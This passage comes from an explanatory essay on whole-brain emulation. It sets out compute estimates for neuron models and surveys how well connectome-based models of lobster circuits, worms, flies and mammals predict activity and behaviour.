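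People usually cite this result to show that neurons are complicated. It is also evidence for a level of description above the biophysics, because the network contains no ion channels or dendrites and still gives nearly the same output. But that description takes a lot of arithmetic. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, and each of the other six combines 128 channels over 35 steps, so each simulated millisecond takes

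(1,278 + 6 × 128) × 35 × 128 ≈ 9.2 × 10⁶ multiplications

Adding up the products doubles this to about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons in real time would then take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which open fully only when the membrane around them is already excited, so neighbouring synapses on a dendrite can amplify one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with a single layer of 128 units between input and output was enough to imitate it. Human neurons may be harder to imitate than those of rats. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth predicted a simulated human cell less accurately than its rat counterpart, partly because human dendrites are larger.

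Much simpler models can also predict many of a neuron's spikes. In 2005 Romain Brette, the critic of the computer analogy, and Wulfram Gerstner published a two-equation model that predicted 96% of a detailed simulated neuron's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. In slices of living cortex, simple models have predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, according to a review by Richard Naud and Gerstner. Some spikes are unpredictable because a real neuron does not respond identically each time it receives the same input. But in these slice experiments, researchers injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites and the NMDA receptors on them.

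The table shows the whole-brain totals for models of different complexity, assuming 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | Whole brain, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses only, one FLOP each | 0.1 to 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| Simple voltage equation | 5 to 13 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Ten dendritic branches, 1,000 synapses updated every millisecond | 1,120 | 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
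| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |

The row with ten branches is Carlsmith's illustration of how to include dendrites with little extra compute. Each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies a nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP to the sum, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results. This takes 1,120 FLOP, 11% more than the 1,010 needed for a neuron without branches. The proportional increase is larger if the program skips silent synapses. At one spike per synapse per second, 1,000 synapses receive one spike per millisecond on average, so adding branches raises the compute for that millisecond from about 11 FLOP to 121.

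Beniaguev's total is more like an upper limit for this particular cell. The researchers think a smaller network could probably do the same job, and they trained theirs to match the voltage and each spike very closely, which a brain's tasks may not require. They propose testing whether a living neuron uses its complexity by teaching one to recognise handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

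Nobody knows how accurate a neuron model has to be, because in most of the brain nobody knows what a given neuron is for. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation, where a model could get the volume and turn-taking right without producing a meaningful sentence.

Where researchers do know a neuron's job, the answer can be simple. One neuron in the locust responds to objects on a collision course. Its firing rate roughly follows the speed at which the object's image expands, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the image grows:

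firing rate ≈ C × speed × e^(−α × size)

The neuron seems to do this multiplication by combining, in its dendrites, signals that represent logarithms and then converting the result back. A collision-warning program could calculate the formula in a few dozen FLOP without simulating the dendrites. That shortcut became available only after people worked out what the neuron computes.

### One rhythm from many different circuits

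The best-known test on a small circuit used the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters, which neuromodulators can switch between rhythms. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reduced the part that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-phase pattern, to three model neurons. They simulated more than 20 million versions, varying the mix of ion channels in each neuron and the strength of each synapse.

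About a fifth of the combinations produced the three phases in the right order. Around 450,000, or 2% of all combinations, also had timing within the range measured in living lobsters. Some of these produced almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their synapses and ion channels differed greatly. Living animals vary in a similar way. David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder found in 2006 that the strength of an ion-channel current in the same identified neuron can differ two- to fourfold between crabs.

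These results support the idea of a functional level. If very different settings produce the same rhythm, a description of the rhythm can leave the settings out. A program that only had to move the stomach muscles at a steady pace could use a timer instead of neurons.

The same results show that it is hard to find that level by looking at anatomy. All the versions came from one wiring diagram, though some had a synapse switched off, and about 80% of them did not produce the rhythm. Averaging measurements from several animals can also produce a model that doesn't work. Suppose a rhythm appears only if the product of two settings is close to 4. One crab might have settings of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. Their averages are 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so a model built from the averages would not produce the rhythm, even though both crabs do.

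Circuits that look alike under normal conditions can behave differently when conditions change. In 2012 Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the circuits of different crabs beyond their usual temperature range and found that the rhythms broke down in different ways. Marder told Carlsmith that the circuit's biophysics partly serves to allow smooth transitions between modes, such as slow and fast rhythms, and that most models cannot reproduce these transitions. A model of one steady rhythm can therefore omit settings that a model would need to respond as a particular crab would.

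### The worm's wiring and its signals

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the diagram as a composite of several worms. Later maps showed that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Worms with these differences still crawl and find food, so many individual connections may not matter much for those abilities.

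Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals:

1. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to one colour of light and revealed their calcium levels, a sign of activity, under another.
2. They activated one neuron in the head every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded.
3. They combined recordings from 113 worms, covering 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.
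4. They simulated the same experiment with synaptic strengths from the wiring diagram and compared the responses.

Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, showed a reliable response. Directly connected pairs were more likely to show one, but many did not. The simulation predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair would have. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements, without adding any new connections. The agreement improved but remained poor.

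Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without wires. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to cells with the right receptors, sometimes within a second. In mutant worms that lack most of this release, the wiring predicted the signals somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of these wireless connections. The mapped network is dense, and several of its main hubs are neurons that few people had studied.

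So a worm's synaptic wiring is not a closed level, because it leaves out signals that affect what happens next. But a model does not necessarily have to include every molecule. The map of measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, even though it does not show how a signal travels. The worms were immobile, and the engineered strain was less active than normal, so signals may flow differently in a crawling worm.

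### What worm simulations can do now

Almost 40 years after White's diagram, nobody has a working model of the whole worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, connects a simulated nervous system to a body with 96 muscles and feeds sensory signals back to the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical.

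BAAIWorm divides neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel. But its developers had electrical recordings to check only five of the neurons, and they applied the settings from those five to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They adjusted the synaptic properties until the simulated activity resembled recordings. The model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. For that reason, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and they report that no worm simulation they reviewed accounts for neuropeptides.

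Another approach learns from recorded neural activity without simulating the biophysics. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Any modern laptop can run a model of the worm's 302 neurons, so worm emulation is limited mainly by missing measurements rather than by FLOP/s.

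### Fly models built from the wiring diagram

Models of the fruit fly have done better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron's voltage leaks back towards its resting value. A spike from another neuron raises the voltage if that neuron's neurotransmitter is excitatory and lowers it if it is inhibitory, by an amount that depends on the number of synapses between the two. When the voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires and resets.

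All the neurons use the same constants. The researchers took these from previous research, except for the strength of a single synapse, which they chose themselves. By the model's equations, about 160 synapses have to be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked for activity in a neuron that helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. That neuron fired in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 types also did, contrary to the model's prediction.

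The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Always predicting "no" would have been right for 92, so the model's ten correct positive predictions are more impressive than its total of 101. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were right. Excluding this screen, the figure was 84%.

The model also predicted a difference between two groups of touch-sensitive neurons that is not obvious from their wiring. Both groups connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming of the antennae, with 103 and 78 synapses, but in the simulation only the first group activated it strongly. Recordings from living flies confirmed this. Inhibition from three other neurons may explain the difference.

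The model's failures follow from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so it missed the role of a neuron that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also made a wrong prediction about a neuron that probably works through a neuropeptide. The model also omits gap junctions, hunger and learning.

### When wiring needs extra constraints

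Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons that help a fly see motion. They took the connections from wiring maps but did not know the neurons' electrical properties or the absolute strength of the synapses. They assumed that neurons of the same type share their properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

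They then compared its activity with the findings of 26 earlier studies. The combined prediction of the ten best of 50 trained networks correctly identified whether cells respond more strongly to light or dark for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the answer. The networks also picked out the cell types known from experiments to detect the direction of motion. When the 734 numbers were given random values, networks with the same wiring still predicted the response to light or dark well, but they poorly predicted which cell types detect the direction of motion.

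Even training did not always lead to the same solution. In some of the 50 networks, a cell type that prefers upward motion in real flies preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The networks with the correct preference had only a slightly lower average task error, at 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups. As with the lobster circuit, the same wiring could do a similar job in more than one way, but most of these networks would not emulate a fly correctly.

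### A fly brain in a simulated body

In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes the mapped nervous system as local circuits that coordinate behaviour together. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned this map into a model of 172,433 neurons. They kept Shiu and colleagues' constants and did not train the model.

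The researchers tested the model outside a body on 15 pathways whose roles in behaviour are known, using criteria they wrote down beforehand. Seven pathways passed. In general, a signal got through if the pathway supplied at least about 2% of the target neuron's input. One failure involved the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. This neuron reaches a leg muscle partly through gap junctions that the map does not show. When the researchers added that connection by hand, the signal got through.

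They then connected the model to a simulated body using two fixed rules. One turned smells and approaching objects into sensory spikes, and the other turned the activity of leg neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies, differing only in random input and starting state, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls.

| Version | Average sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
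| Same number of connections per neuron, different partners | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body (a centre for smell and learning) disabled | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

Replaying the leg commands with the senses switched off reached only 2% of the sources. The result is good evidence that the wiring diagram holds much of what a fly needs for this task, and that simple neurons are enough to use it.

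Minnick and colleagues also included one kind of learning, in which dopamine weakened synapses at the output of the mushroom body. The simulated fly came to avoid an odour it had previously approached. But the model needed a correction before this learning could be specific to one odour. In real flies, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main cells. In the model, every odour activated 68% of them, so anything the fly learned about one odour would have applied to all the others. Reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength brought the typical figure down to 6.8%.

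The step rule also made the simulated fly turn away from the side on which a steering neuron was activated, whereas a real fly turns towards that side. A model can therefore reach the right place even when some of its parts work incorrectly.

### Realistic behaviour from the wrong brain

An earlier fly simulation attracted far more public attention. In March 2026 a video from the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that Shiu and colleagues' brain model controlled the fly through a few neurons chosen by hand. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turned those neurons' signals into leg movements. The simulated eyes sent signals to the brain model, but these had little effect on what the fly did. Eon Systems says the result does not prove that structure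 alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that realistic movement can be misleading. They connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. Signals from the fly's legs reached the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and an artificial network learned to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the legs. The simulated fly walked much like a real one. Brunton and colleagues believe that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well in place of the worm's wiring, because all the learning happened in the artificial network.

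A test of a brain model therefore needs to compare it with a version that has the wrong wiring. Minnick and colleagues included one, and it failed the task. Their model also had no trained translator that could have made up for bad wiring. Their experiment is much stronger evidence than a realistic video, but it covers only a few of a fly's behaviours.

### Similar activity in different mammals

Nobody can run this kind of test on a mammal yet. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped at synapse level is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, or 0.2% of the brain. In a human sample of similar size, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. No method has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same individual. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*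 announces a preliminary dataset that does so for a larval zebrafish.

Studies of mammals instead look for patterns in the activity of many neurons. If x(t) lists the firing rates of the neurons recorded in one animal and y(t) those in another, nobody can pair the neurons one by one. But a computer can look for two sets of weights, A and B, that make a small number of combined signals match:

A x(t) ≈ B y(t)

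In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023), Mostafa Safaie and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets and of mice pulling a joystick. Within each species, the combined signals from different animals matched closely once they were aligned. A program trained to work out one animal's movements from its neural activity could then do the same for another animal. In 2020, Juan Gallego and colleagues had found that such signals also stay stable within one monkey for up to two years, although the electrodes pick up different neurons over time.

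This suggests that different brains share a level of description, even though their neurons do not correspond. But the computer fits A and B to make the signals match, and animals making the same movement should have some activity in common anyway. A few shared signals about reaching contain very little of what one monkey knows, and a match does not show that the level is closed.

### When the neurons change but the behaviour stays

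Some neurons change their roles while an animal keeps doing the same task. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded from the parietal cortex of mice trained to run through a virtual maze. Over several weeks, many neurons stopped being active at their usual point in the task and others took their place, but the mice performed as well as before. In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues reported drift in the mouse olfactory cortex. A program trained to identify odours from the neurons' activity on the first day did little better than chance a month later.

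Drift does not occur everywhere, and some of it may reflect changes in behaviour that experimenters miss. Kristopher Jensen and colleagues (2022) recorded from the motor cortex and striatum, a deeper region involved in movement, while rats performed a practised sequence of movements. Individual neurons kept nearly the same activity for weeks. Most of the small changes in their activity matched gradual changes in how the rats moved.

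Where drift is real, an ability does not depend on particular neurons keeping their roles. That looks a little like software moving to new hardware, except that the move is gradual and stays inside one brain, where the other neurons can adjust to it. An emulation with frozen synapses could probably ignore drift, since a scan would capture all the neurons in roles that fit together. If the emulation kept learning, its neurons might drift too, and it would need whatever process keeps a mouse's behaviour stable while its neurons change.
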